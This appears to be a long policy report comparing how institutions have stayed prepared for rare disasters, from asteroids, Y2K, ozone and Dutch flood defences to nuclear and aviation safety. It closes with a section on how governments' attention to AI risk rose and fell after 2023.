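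The main obstacle is equipment. Bruce Betts, chief scientist of the Planetary Society, told ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) that existing telescopes were not sensitive enough. Some asteroids are as dark as charcoal, and others stay close to the Sun in the sky, where ground-based telescopes can't see them. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) lists 2,698 new near-Earth objects of all sizes for the year so far, a few hundred fewer than in 2025. The fall could reflect a loss of effort, but it could also reflect the weather or a shortage of easy targets.

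Spending rose during these quiet years, the reverse of attention decay. NASA's budget for finding asteroids and planning a defence went from about $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012, $40 million in 2014 and $50 million in 2016. By 2019 it was about $150 million, much of it for testing whether a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course. The increase between 2009 and 2012 did not follow an impact. It came around the time that the Obama administration was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid, which gave NASA a second reason to look for asteroids.

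### What Chelyabinsk added

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 19 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The explosion injured about 1,500 people and caused $33 million in damage, according to Wiener and Hamilton. Three years later NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office. In *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg link the office's creation to the explosion and to growing concern about impacts.

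The Chelyabinsk explosion probably helped, but it had less influence than its fame suggests. Spending had already grown fivefold by 2012. NASA's own auditors gave it another reason to reorganise in 2014, when they criticised the programme as poorly integrated and short of oversight. The asteroid, at 19 metres, was also far too small to be covered by either target Congress had set, so meeting both would not have given Chelyabinsk any warning.

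### Hitting an asteroid, and finding the rest

In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 151 metres wide that circles a larger one. The collision shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes, according to ESA, whose Hera spacecraft arrived in November 2026 and photographed a crater as wide as the asteroid. The test showed that a collision can move an asteroid of roughly the size that Congress wants NASA to find. The world still lacks a defence, because nobody keeps a similar spacecraft ready, and a small push works only if astronomers spot the asteroid years in advance.

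That makes the next survey telescope more urgent than another deflection test. The NEO Surveyor will look for asteroids' heat from space, so it can detect dark ones. Landis and colleagues describe how the project changed from a science mission, an early version of which lost a NASA competition in 2015, into a planetary defence mission. When NASA approved further development, UCLA reported a launch date of 2026. In early 2022, NASA proposed cutting the telescope's budget for the following year to about a quarter of the planned amount, to help pay for other missions. NASA's inspector general later found that a lack of funds had delayed the launch to 2028, according to The Washington Times (2026).

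The project has since recovered some of that time. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) reports that in May 2026 engineers were assembling and testing the spacecraft for a launch no earlier than September 2027. In October, NASA (2026) reported progress on the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component. Space Odyssey Hub's *NEO Surveyor* puts the total cost above $1.4 billion. Mainzer (2023), who leads the mission, expects it to find most of the asteroids over 140 metres in five years. NASA hopes to find more than 90 per cent of them within ten years of launch, about 17 years after the deadline.

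Missing a deadline set by Congress had no obvious penalty. But the asteroid catalogue compiled so far lasts better than most precautions, because it stays useful for decades if someone occasionally checks the orbits.

### Who pays for asteroid defence?

American taxpayers pay for most of the search for near-Earth objects. Landis and colleagues credit NASA-funded projects with discovering more than 98 per cent of those known by early 2023. Other countries can benefit without contributing, but Wiener and Hamilton argue that one large country may be willing to protect everyone because it wants to protect itself and gain prestige. The search costs little for a government, and no industry loses money from it.

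International arrangements for dealing with asteroids are weaker. Two groups endorsed by the United Nations share warnings and plan missions, but membership is voluntary. No country has to collect or share data on a threatening asteroid, or help another country deflect one. A country that tried to deflect an asteroid and failed could be liable for the damage on the ground even if it had not been careless. So punishment could matter here, but it would discourage countries from attempting a deflection.

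Preparing for one catastrophe can also make another more likely, which Wiener calls a risk-risk trade-off. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Wiener and Hamilton discuss limiting the technology but recognise that doing so would leave people more exposed to natural impacts.

The history of asteroid defence supports Wiener's view that experts worry first. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* gives far-sighted scientist-activists much of the credit for that defence. The history fits less well with his view that the public cares less than experts do. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while 12 per cent said the same of sending astronauts back to the Moon. But respondents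 did not have to give anything up to say this, and NASA was spending far more on the Moon.

### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computers stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers had warned about this for decades, but most organisations began serious repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. By then, some systems were already failing. In 1997, a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because the registers crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. Anyone who doubted the problem could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward.

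Everyone knew the deadline for fixing the Y2K bug, and nobody could postpone it. Each organisation also paid mainly to protect itself. The US Commerce Department estimated the national cost at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent $8 billion to $9 billion. Fear of punishment worked well because courts would still be able to penalise companies whose systems failed in January 2000. Companies worried so much about lawsuits that Congress limited their liability in 1999.

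Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the money spent on preventing Y2K computer failures was necessary. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small businesses that did little also had few problems. That is good evidence that some of the spending was wasteful and that many faults could have been fixed after they appeared, but not that all the repairs were unnecessary. Places that did little often depended less on old computers, and they could use software that suppliers had already repaired for others.

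Some of the faults that remained were serious. The United States lost the ability to process images from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. These cases show that the danger was real, but not how much damage would have followed without the repairs.

Governments closed their Year 2000 offices within months of the date change, which was the right decision because the hazard had an end date. The case therefore shows that institutions can prepare intensively for a few years, but it provides little evidence about whether they can keep it up for longer.

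### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. One planned experiment would have put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a relative of human gut bacteria. In 1974 Paul Berg, whose laboratory had planned it, and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975, and agreed that most work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed rules in 1976.

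The scientists acted on their own reasoning about what might happen, without an accident or near miss to prompt them. They accepted delays and the cost of safer laboratories, but they also hoped that restraint would keep legislators from writing stricter rules. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none.

The NIH began relaxing its rules within three years, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from the strictest ones. Unlike the erosion of building codes, this followed a change in the evidence. Researchers had found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacteria survived poorly in people, and had tested whether bacteria carrying a virus's DNA could infect mice. Thousands of experiments had also been done without harm, which was much stronger evidence than a few years without a hurricane. The historian Susan Wright argued that commercial and scientific competition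 drove the change more than the evidence did. Both the evidence and the competition favored looser rules, so we can't tell from the outcome which was decisive.

Part of the system long outlasted the original alarm. The NIH's national advisory committee on this research kept its original role until 2019, and local committees still review experiments.

### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Then in May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

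The ozone hole was an obvious warning, but its influence on the CFC negotiations is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that it did not drive the talks, because scientists had not yet established its cause. That may be true of the negotiators' formal arguments, although they could hardly have forgotten about the hole. Its influence is clearer after March 1988, when a scientific panel confirmed that CFCs were depleting ozone. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production.

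A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and they expected to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest, supported international limits in 1986. American companies had already lost most of their spray-can business and had good reason to want foreign competitors to face the same rules. Richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch from CFCs.

Institutions have paid attention to the ozone layer for almost 40 years. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new agreement. Scientists were still monitoring the atmosphere decades after the ozone hole stopped being front-page news, and in 2018 they detected unexpected emissions of a banned CFC. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

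### What the successes share

| Danger | What stood in for a disaster | Who bore the cost | How long attention lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | The dinosaurs' extinction, a near miss, Jupiter and Chelyabinsk | Mostly US taxpayers | 28 years since the first target, and continuing |
| Year 2000 faults | A fixed date, tests and early failures | Owners of the computers | About five years, ending as planned |
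| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' reasoning about future experiments | Researchers and their funders | Strictest rules about three years, some oversight about 50 |
| Ozone loss | A chemical theory, then the Antarctic hole | CFC producers and users, with aid from richer countries | Almost 40 years |

In all four cases, the people who could have blocked the precaution either stood to gain from it or had too little to lose to fight hard. The total cost, which was far higher for the Year 2000 repairs than for asteroid defence, mattered less than whether those who paid were protecting themselves, their reputations or their future business. For South Florida's builders, by contrast, a strong building code cost money and mostly protected other people.

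In three of the cases, officials could also track progress easily by counting asteroids found, computers repaired or tonnes of CFCs produced. Asilomar had no comparable measure, which may be one reason people still disagree about whether its rules were too strict. Non-specialists could understand the evidence in the other three cases. Asilomar shows that experts can sometimes act without such evidence when they control the dangerous activity themselves, but it is a single case from a small field with few commercial interests at the time.

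Only the Year 2000 case shows a deadline working, and that deadline came from the calendar. The deadline that Congress set for finding smaller asteroids passed with less than half of the work done. Likewise, only the ozone treaty shows the advantage of having a manufacturer with a substitute to sell. There is slightly more evidence that a disaster elsewhere can prompt action at home. Thalidomide's harm to children abroad helped strengthen American drug law, much as a comet's collision with Jupiter helped prompt the search for asteroids.

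These cases are famous because institutions acted, so they can't show how often warnings succeed when no disaster has happened. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of such warnings made before anybody knew the outcome, including those officials ignored. NASA's 1992 proposal for a telescope network would be on that list.

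## Which institutions have stayed prepared through quiet decades?

NASA has searched for large asteroids on Congress's orders for 28 years, but some institutions have stayed prepared for a rare disaster for much longer. Some rely on laws, taxes and long contracts that limit what later officials can decide. Others collect evidence about the danger in years when it does no harm. Critics of high-reliability research have pointed out that studying only the institutions that stayed prepared can make luck look like good design, so it helps to compare them with institutions that had similar features and failed.

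### How the Dutch keep paying for dikes

In February 1953 a North Sea storm broke dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. The country then began building a vast system of dams and barriers along the coast, but attention to the rivers faded. The original plan required river dikes to withstand a flood with a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening each year. People living along the rivers objected to losing old houses and landscapes, and in 1977 a government commission relaxed the target to 1 in 1,250. Work remained slow until 1995, when the rivers nearly overflowed and about 250,000 people had to leave their homes. A law that took effect the next year set standards for all the main flood defences and required regular checks.

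Since 2017 the law has set a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each of 237 stretches of dike, dune, dam and barrier. The minimum level of protection appears in the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), a letter to parliament. Nobody behind these defences should have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. In simplified form, a person's yearly chance of dying is

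*p* × (1 − *e*) × *m*

where *p* is the yearly chance of a flood, *e* is the share of people who reach safety in time and *m* is the chance that the flood kills someone who doesn't. Suppose that *m* is 1 per cent. If nobody can escape, the chance of a flood must be no more than 1 in 1,000 a year. If nine people in ten can escape, 1 in 100 is enough. The law requires more where a flood could kill many people at once or do great economic damage.

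In a January 2026 letter, the government announced plans to relax some of these standards. The standard for the island of Schiermonnikoog would go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, partly because earlier calculations had underestimated people's chances of reaching safety. This resembles the cuts to Florida's wind standards, and the government acknowledges in the letter that rising costs make such adjustments more important. But the limit on the chance of dying stays the same, and anyone who doubts the change can challenge the new estimates. In Florida, Dade County's builders never had to show that roofs fastened with staples met any stated limit on risk.

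Managers of Dutch flood defences must test them against the legal standard at least every 12 years, and a national inspectorate, the ILT, checks the assessments. The ILT's *Landelijk veiligheidsbeeld primaire keringen* (2023) reported that only 38 per cent of the stretches met the standard at the end of 2022. The *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023) adds that 26 per cent fell far short of it.

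These figures look worse than they are, because each stretch gets the grade of its weakest point and the standards are based on the population, economy and climate expected in 2050, the legal deadline for meeting them. The pace of the work is more worrying. After ten years, about 230 of the 1,400 kilometres that need strengthening now meet the standard. That is 23 kilometres a year, and finishing the remaining 1,170 by 2050 would require 49 a year. If the 2023 estimate of nearly 2,000 kilometres is more accurate, the pace would have to triple.

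The national government pays half the cost of this work, and the country's 21 water boards pay the rest. Some of these boards date from the Middle Ages. Voters elect most board members, and the boards levy their own taxes, so their half doesn't come from a budget shared with schools or hospitals. The national share comes from the Delta Fund, which has about €2.1 billion for all its water projects in 2026 and a spending plan that runs decades ahead.

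Even so, the money falls short. Contributions to dike strengthening at the 2023 rate would total about €12.6 billion by 2050, while the ministry's central estimate of the cost was about €24 billion, with a wide margin of error. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting*, which also covers other water projects, puts the budget for 2015 to 2050 at €29 billion and the cost at €38 billion. The government has agreed to extra money for 2030 to 2036 and will decide in 2030 whether to add more, according to the ministry's *antwoord op de vragen over het jaarverslag van het Deltafonds*. Long-term plans for water can also change. In October 2026 the infrastructure minister answered parliamentary questions about moving €567 million from a programme for large waters to the repair of concrete infrastructure, starting in 2033 (Karremans (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over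 de prioritering*).

The Dutch also have a delta commissioner, who reports every year on what the country needs. A 2012 law made the post permanent, and the cabinet has to respond to each report. In September 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, said that spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation had to rise from about 1 per cent of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2 per cent, according to DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). He can't force the cabinet to agree, but his reports make the shortfall public even when there has been no flood.

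The same programme also covers freshwater supply, for which measurable goals still have to be set, so it allows a rough comparison (Deltaprogramma's *Van maakbaar naar weerbaar* (2026)). The programme estimates that it is 82 per cent of the way to giving everyone basic flood protection, but only about 10 per cent of the way to its freshwater goal. The national audit office found that almost three-quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 had run late (Algemene Rekenkamer's *Zorgen over zoetwater* (2026)). Legal standards probably explain some of the difference, but flood defence also started much earlier, and saving fresh water means asking farmers to change how they use their land.

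In the 73 years since the 1953 flood, the main Dutch flood defences have not had another disaster like it. Some of that may be luck, and the Dutch learn much more about their dikes from testing them than from the absence of floods.

### California's school buildings

On 10 March 1933 an earthquake near Long Beach, California, destroyed 70 schools and badly damaged 120 more. It struck just before six in the evening, when the classrooms were empty. A month later California adopted the Field Act, which still governs public school construction there.

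Under the act, state engineers must approve the plans for a new public school before work begins. A state-approved inspector then follows construction, and the architect, engineer, contractor and inspector must each confirm, under penalty of perjury, that the building matches the plans. These checks are far stricter than the hurried inspections in South Florida before Hurricane Andrew.

No school built under the Field Act has collapsed in an earthquake, and no pupil has died in one. But California's large earthquakes have struck outside school hours. Those of 1952, 1971 and 1994 came between four and six in the morning, and the one in 1989 came just after five in the afternoon. The lack of deaths is therefore weak evidence that the act works, and damage to buildings is a better measure. After the 1952 earthquake in Kern County, engineers found severe damage in many older brick and concrete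 schools and little in those built under the act. Some of that difference may be because the Field Act schools were newer, though in South Florida the newer houses did worse.

The Field Act applied only to new construction, so many older schools stayed in use until further laws forced districts to repair or abandon them in the 1970s. Enforcement also weakened, though the Act remained in force. In 2011, almost 80 years after it passed, the news organisation California Watch reported that at least 20,000 school building projects, from fire alarms to whole classrooms, had never received their final safety certificates. Some of the projects were minor, and missing paperwork doesn't prove that a building is unsafe, but the agency responsible for the Act had stopped insisting on final certification.

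### Insurance that is hard to drop

Owners can let flood insurance lapse by doing nothing when the renewal notice arrives. Jaffee, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2010), in *Long-Term Property Insurance*, proposed policies that would last 5, 10 or 20 years and stay with the house when it is sold. Insurers could also combine the policy with a long-term loan for flood-proofing, and the savings from a lower premium would help repay the loan.

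The precedent for long-term flood insurance is the American mortgage, which usually lasted one to three years in the 1920s and now commonly lasts 30. The potential gain is large, because most American flood policies lapse within five years. But the proposal is based on a simple economic model, and no trial has shown how many people would buy such a policy. The insurer would also have to promise a price, or a rule for changing it, years before knowing how the risk would develop.

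Requiring people to buy insurance is the more common approach, though many American mortgage lenders don't enforce the requirement. Jaffee and colleagues report that after a 1998 flood in Vermont, officials found that 84 per cent of affected homeowners in high-risk zones had no flood insurance. The law had required 45 per cent of those uninsured homeowners to buy it. Lenders seldom paid fines for failing to enforce the requirement, and many sold the mortgages to banks in other parts of the country that knew little about the local risk.

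Some evidence suggests that people keep flood insurance longer when it is required. Half of the policies bought in 2012 were in official floodplains, compared with 72 per cent of policies that had lasted more than ten years, according to Resources. If half of new policies had always been in floodplains, a policy there would have been about 2.6 times as likely to last that long as one elsewhere. But people in floodplains also face more danger, and many of the longest-held policies were on older houses with lower premiums. The effect of the requirement itself is uncertain, especially as Michel-Kerjan and colleagues found no significant difference among new policies.

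Since the 1940s, anyone in New Zealand who insures a house against fire has automatically paid for public earthquake cover as well, so homeowners don't have to decide whether to buy it. When earthquakes struck Christchurch in 2010 and 2011, well over 90 per cent of homes had this cover. In California, where earthquake cover is optional and expensive, only about one insured home in eight has it. But the New Zealand scheme also weakened over time, because the most it would pay for a house stayed at NZ$100,000 from 1993 until 2019 while the cost of rebuilding rose.

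### Learning from flights that landed safely

Laws and contracts can keep a precaution in place, but people need other evidence to know whether it still works. US aviation has gone furthest in collecting such evidence from flights on which nobody gets hurt.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood when they could begin their descent. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

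The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such mistakes. Few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports. They are useful for finding unknown hazards, but they are a poor measure of how common a hazard is because reporting is voluntary.

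Recorded flight data help to fill that gap. Since 2007, airlines have pooled their data and safety reports in a programme that MITRE, an independent research organisation, runs for them and the FAA. One airline might dismiss three worrying approaches to an airport in a year, while 20 airlines together would see 60 and notice that they all involved the same runway. The airlines agree not to use the data to compete with one another, and the FAA agrees not to use them for punishment.

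In the late 1990s, a team from industry and government aimed to cut the risk of death on US airlines by 80 per cent in ten years, and it later estimated that it had cut the risk by 83 per cent. From February 2009 to January 2025, no accident involving a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. Better aircraft and cockpit alarms also contributed, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from sharing data.

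The run ended when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that data available to the FAA had shown the danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport came within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The helicopter route stayed open because nobody had a clear duty to act once such encounters passed a certain number.

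### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation, but it threatened the whole industry. Operators realised that the public would not carefully distinguish one company's reactors from another's. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the industry's response *Hostages of Each Other*.

By the end of 1979, American nuclear power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects each American plant about every two years, using a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work for a couple of weeks and grades the plant. The grades are confidential, which encourages openness, but chief executives hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A poor grade can also raise what a company pays the industry's mutual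 insurer.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) needed a regulator's backing. Its inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal regulator shut the plant down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the directors of the company that ran the plant that their managers had failed, and the top executives soon left. Without the shutdown, the directors might have gone on ignoring the criticism.

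The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Each shutdown indicates a fault, but it also costs the owner money, and government rules became stricter after 1979, so INPO, the industry's peer-inspection body, deserves only part of the credit. Peer inspectors can also miss large problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold in the pressure. Neither INPO nor government inspectors had stopped the corrosion.

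After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators. The company that ran the Fukushima plant in Japan was a member, but before the tsunami of 2011 the association's reviews focused much more on how well people ran their plants than on whether the plants could survive an extreme natural disaster. Afterwards the association broadened its reviews and made them more frequent.

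### Drills and imaginary weapons

A drill lets people practise for an event they may never see. American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years, and federal evaluators can require another if they find serious failings. Evaluations of drills mostly measure whether participants feel more confident or follow the plan better, since few participants later face a real emergency.

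The 2011 tsunami in the Japanese city of Kamaishi showed that drills can teach the wrong response as effectively as the right one. Nearly all of the city's almost 3,000 schoolchildren survived, many because they had practised running to high ground and kept going when their first refuge looked unsafe. But residents of one district had held evacuation drills at a community centre near the coast, because it was easier for older people to reach than the official refuge on higher ground. Many went there on the day, and more than 100 are thought to have died.

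Airport screeners get far more practice. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they notice the threat, and the software then reveals that it was fake. It also alerts them if they miss one. This partly counteracts the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

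The software also measures attention directly. Suppose a screener examines 1,000 bags a day and one in 50 contains a fake threat, which makes 100 tests in a five-day week. If the screener usually catches 90 but now catches 75, they have probably become less careful, and a supervisor can see this without waiting for a real bomb.

Evaluations have found that screeners detect more threats after training on such images, especially weapons of the types they have practised on. It is less clear how well the training carries over to weapons the software has never shown them. In 2015, according to leaked results, undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 tests. Some of the items were hidden on people rather than in bags, so the tests didn't directly measure how well the software works. But they show that a system can perform very badly overall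 even when one part of it scores well.

### The island that remembered

A tsunami in 1907 killed a large share of the people on Simeulue, an island off Sumatra in Indonesia. The survivors' descendants passed on the story in conversation, poems and lullabies, along with a local word for the wave, *smong*. Islanders learned from it to run to the hills if the ground shook hard and the sea drew back.

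On 26 December 2004, one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded began near the Indonesian island of Simeulue. The first waves reached its northern coast about ten minutes later, with no official warning. Seven of Simeulue's roughly 78,000 people died, compared with around 167,000 dead or missing in the rest of Indonesia.

The island's hills are close to the shore, so its people had a better chance than those on the flat coast around Banda Aceh. But they still had to know to run for high ground, and interviews after the disaster found that they had run because of the story. The story had lasted 97 years, whereas Fanta and colleagues found that the memory of Czech floods lasted only a single generation.

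The difference may come from what people had to do to act on each memory. A Czech villager who heeded the memory of a flood had to permanently give up good land by the river. People on Simeulue had to do almost nothing until the ground shook, and frequent earthquakes gave families a reason to repeat the story. This makes oral tradition a good model for emergency responses but a poor one for precautions that cost money every year.

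### Boards and taxes in New Orleans

Before Hurricane Katrina, New Orleans's institutions looked much like the Dutch ones. Local levee boards collected their own property taxes, and the Army Corps of Engineers designed and built the main defences. Yet in August 2005 the levees and floodwalls failed in about 50 places, and water covered 80 per cent of the city. Some of the canal walls gave way before the water reached the top of them.

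The Orleans Levee Board had money, but much of its attention went to an airport, marinas and other property it also managed. A Senate inquiry criticised it for neglecting its main job. Its yearly inspection with the Army Corps of Engineers covered about 100 miles of levee in a few hours.

The project also moved too slowly. Congress approved it in 1965, after Hurricane Betsy flooded the city, and the Corps expected to finish in about 13 years. By 2005, it expected to finish in 2015. It had based the design on a model hurricane from 1959 and did not update it when the weather service described a stronger one in 1979. Some of the walls were also lower than intended because the land was sinking and engineers had used outdated measurements of its height.

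The Corps had largely checked its own engineering. It also had little to fear from the courts, because a 1928 law protects the federal government from claims over failed flood defences. In 2008 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the canal walls for that reason, while harshly criticising the Corps's work. Louisiana has since merged most of the local boards into two regional authorities and requires many of their members to have relevant expertise.

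### How the Boeing 737 MAX got approved

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The FAA must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it lets qualified employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. The government couldn't easily hire enough specialists to do it all itself, and this arrangement had coincided with decades of improving safety. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated to the company 28 of the 87 parts of the certification plan for Boeing's 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

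During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Boeing's representatives had to satisfy the FAA while working for a company that was racing to catch up with Airbus. In a 2016 survey of these representatives, 39 per cent reported undue pressure.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes happened in the industry with perhaps the best system for learning from near misses. That system depends on data from past flights, which a new design lacks. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

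Boeing lost more than $20 billion because of the crashes. The prospect of such losses should have been a powerful reason for care, but it only motivates managers who believe an accident is likely enough to matter, and the savings from a faster approval were immediate.

### Six things to look for

These cases suggest a checklist of six features. Nobody has tested these features in a controlled experiment, so the ratings below are judgements.

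| Feature | Evidence for it | Evidence of its limits | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable legal duty | Dutch flood protection is further along than freshwater supply | Congress's target for smaller asteroids passed unmet | Moderate |
| Money outside the yearly budget contest | Dutch water boards; BioShield outlasted its ten-year funding while state health grants shrank | New Orleans had dedicated taxes | Moderate |
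| Scheduled retesting | Dutch tests found weak dikes before a flood did | Brief inspections in New Orleans; missed corrosion at Davis-Besse | Moderate |
| Evidence other than disasters | Fake threats and feedback improve detection; airlines find shared hazards | Near misses at Reagan Airport did not close the helicopter route | Strong for finding problems, weaker for fixing them |
| Independence from the regulated | Pilots reported to NASA more readily than to the FAA; Boeing and Dade County show the danger of its absence | INPO belongs to the industry it inspects | Moderate |
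| Someone who pays for lapses | Nuclear insurance; fear of lawsuits before 2000 | Boeing's potential losses did not prevent the crashes | Weak to moderate |

These features seem to depend on one another. Money from a dedicated levee tax can go to an airport if nobody measures the levee, and collecting near-miss data does little good if no one has to respond to it. The strongest argument for scheduled retesting is that it turns a gradual decline into a failed test on a particular date, which officials can act on. But the test has to change as knowledge improves, because New Orleans might have passed every inspection against a 1959 hurricane standard and still been unsafe.

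Inspectors can be partly independent. INPO's inspectors come from the industry, but a plant's managers don't choose its grade, and its competitors suffer if the inspectors are lenient, whereas Boeing's competitors had no similar reason to inspect the MAX. American law strengthens the nuclear companies' incentive by making every reactor owner contribute to the compensation, currently up to about $160 million per reactor, if an accident anywhere in the country exhausts the damaged plant's insurance.

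Penalties seem to work better when they follow a lapse rather than a disaster. An insurer can raise a nuclear operator's premium after a bad inspection, while the managers responsible are still in their jobs. A lawsuit over a flood may come decades after the bad decision, and such a lawsuit failed in New Orleans.

Most of these institutions began after people had died, or at least after an accident that frightened an industry, so they are better evidence of how attention lasts than of how it begins. But some of their later features were added in quieter times. US airlines began pooling data in 2007, during a run of unusually safe years. The Dutch created the Delta Fund and the permanent commissioner after a committee reported on rising seas in 2008, three years after they had seen what Katrina's flooding did to a modern city. Both countries were adding to institutions that already had staff,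 money and a recognised purpose, which is probably much easier than founding one.

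## How has attention to AI risk risen and fallen since 2023?

Governments first spent substantial money on addressing the dangers of advanced AI in 2023, although no AI system had yet caused anything close to catastrophic harm. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had drawn some of the attention a disaster would have, because millions of people tried the chatbot and saw how capable the technology had become. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

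Public concern also grew in Britain, where the share of people who named AI as a top threat to human survival jumped by 10 percentage points after six years of tracking, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023).

In November 2023 Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test new models. President Biden had just ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Experts' warnings had drawn some attention from institutions without a disaster, as at Asilomar. Unlike the biologists there, who had postponed their riskiest experiments before they met, the AI companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement kept building larger models.

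### From safety to competition

Arguments about cost followed in 2024, much as Downs's cycle would predict. California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm, and several big AI companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

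In 2025 national governments changed how they talked about AI. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump cancelled Biden's AI order. In February France hosted a successor to the Bletchley summit, called it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment. US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

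Outside national governments, attention held up better. The US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and California and New York adopted AI safety laws later that year. In October, campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it can be built safely. More than 50,000 people signed their statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

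### What happened to the institutes' money

Both institutes changed their names, but their budgets changed less. The British AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. By May 2026, it was becoming a model for other countries, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $10 million from Congress for 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The British institute's budget is almost nine times as large at recent exchange rates. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, an article on a website about grants, reports that CAISI received the same amount in 2024 and 2025. The article is a weak source for a funding trend, but if it is right, CAISI's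 funding did not fall in cash terms when the administration changed.

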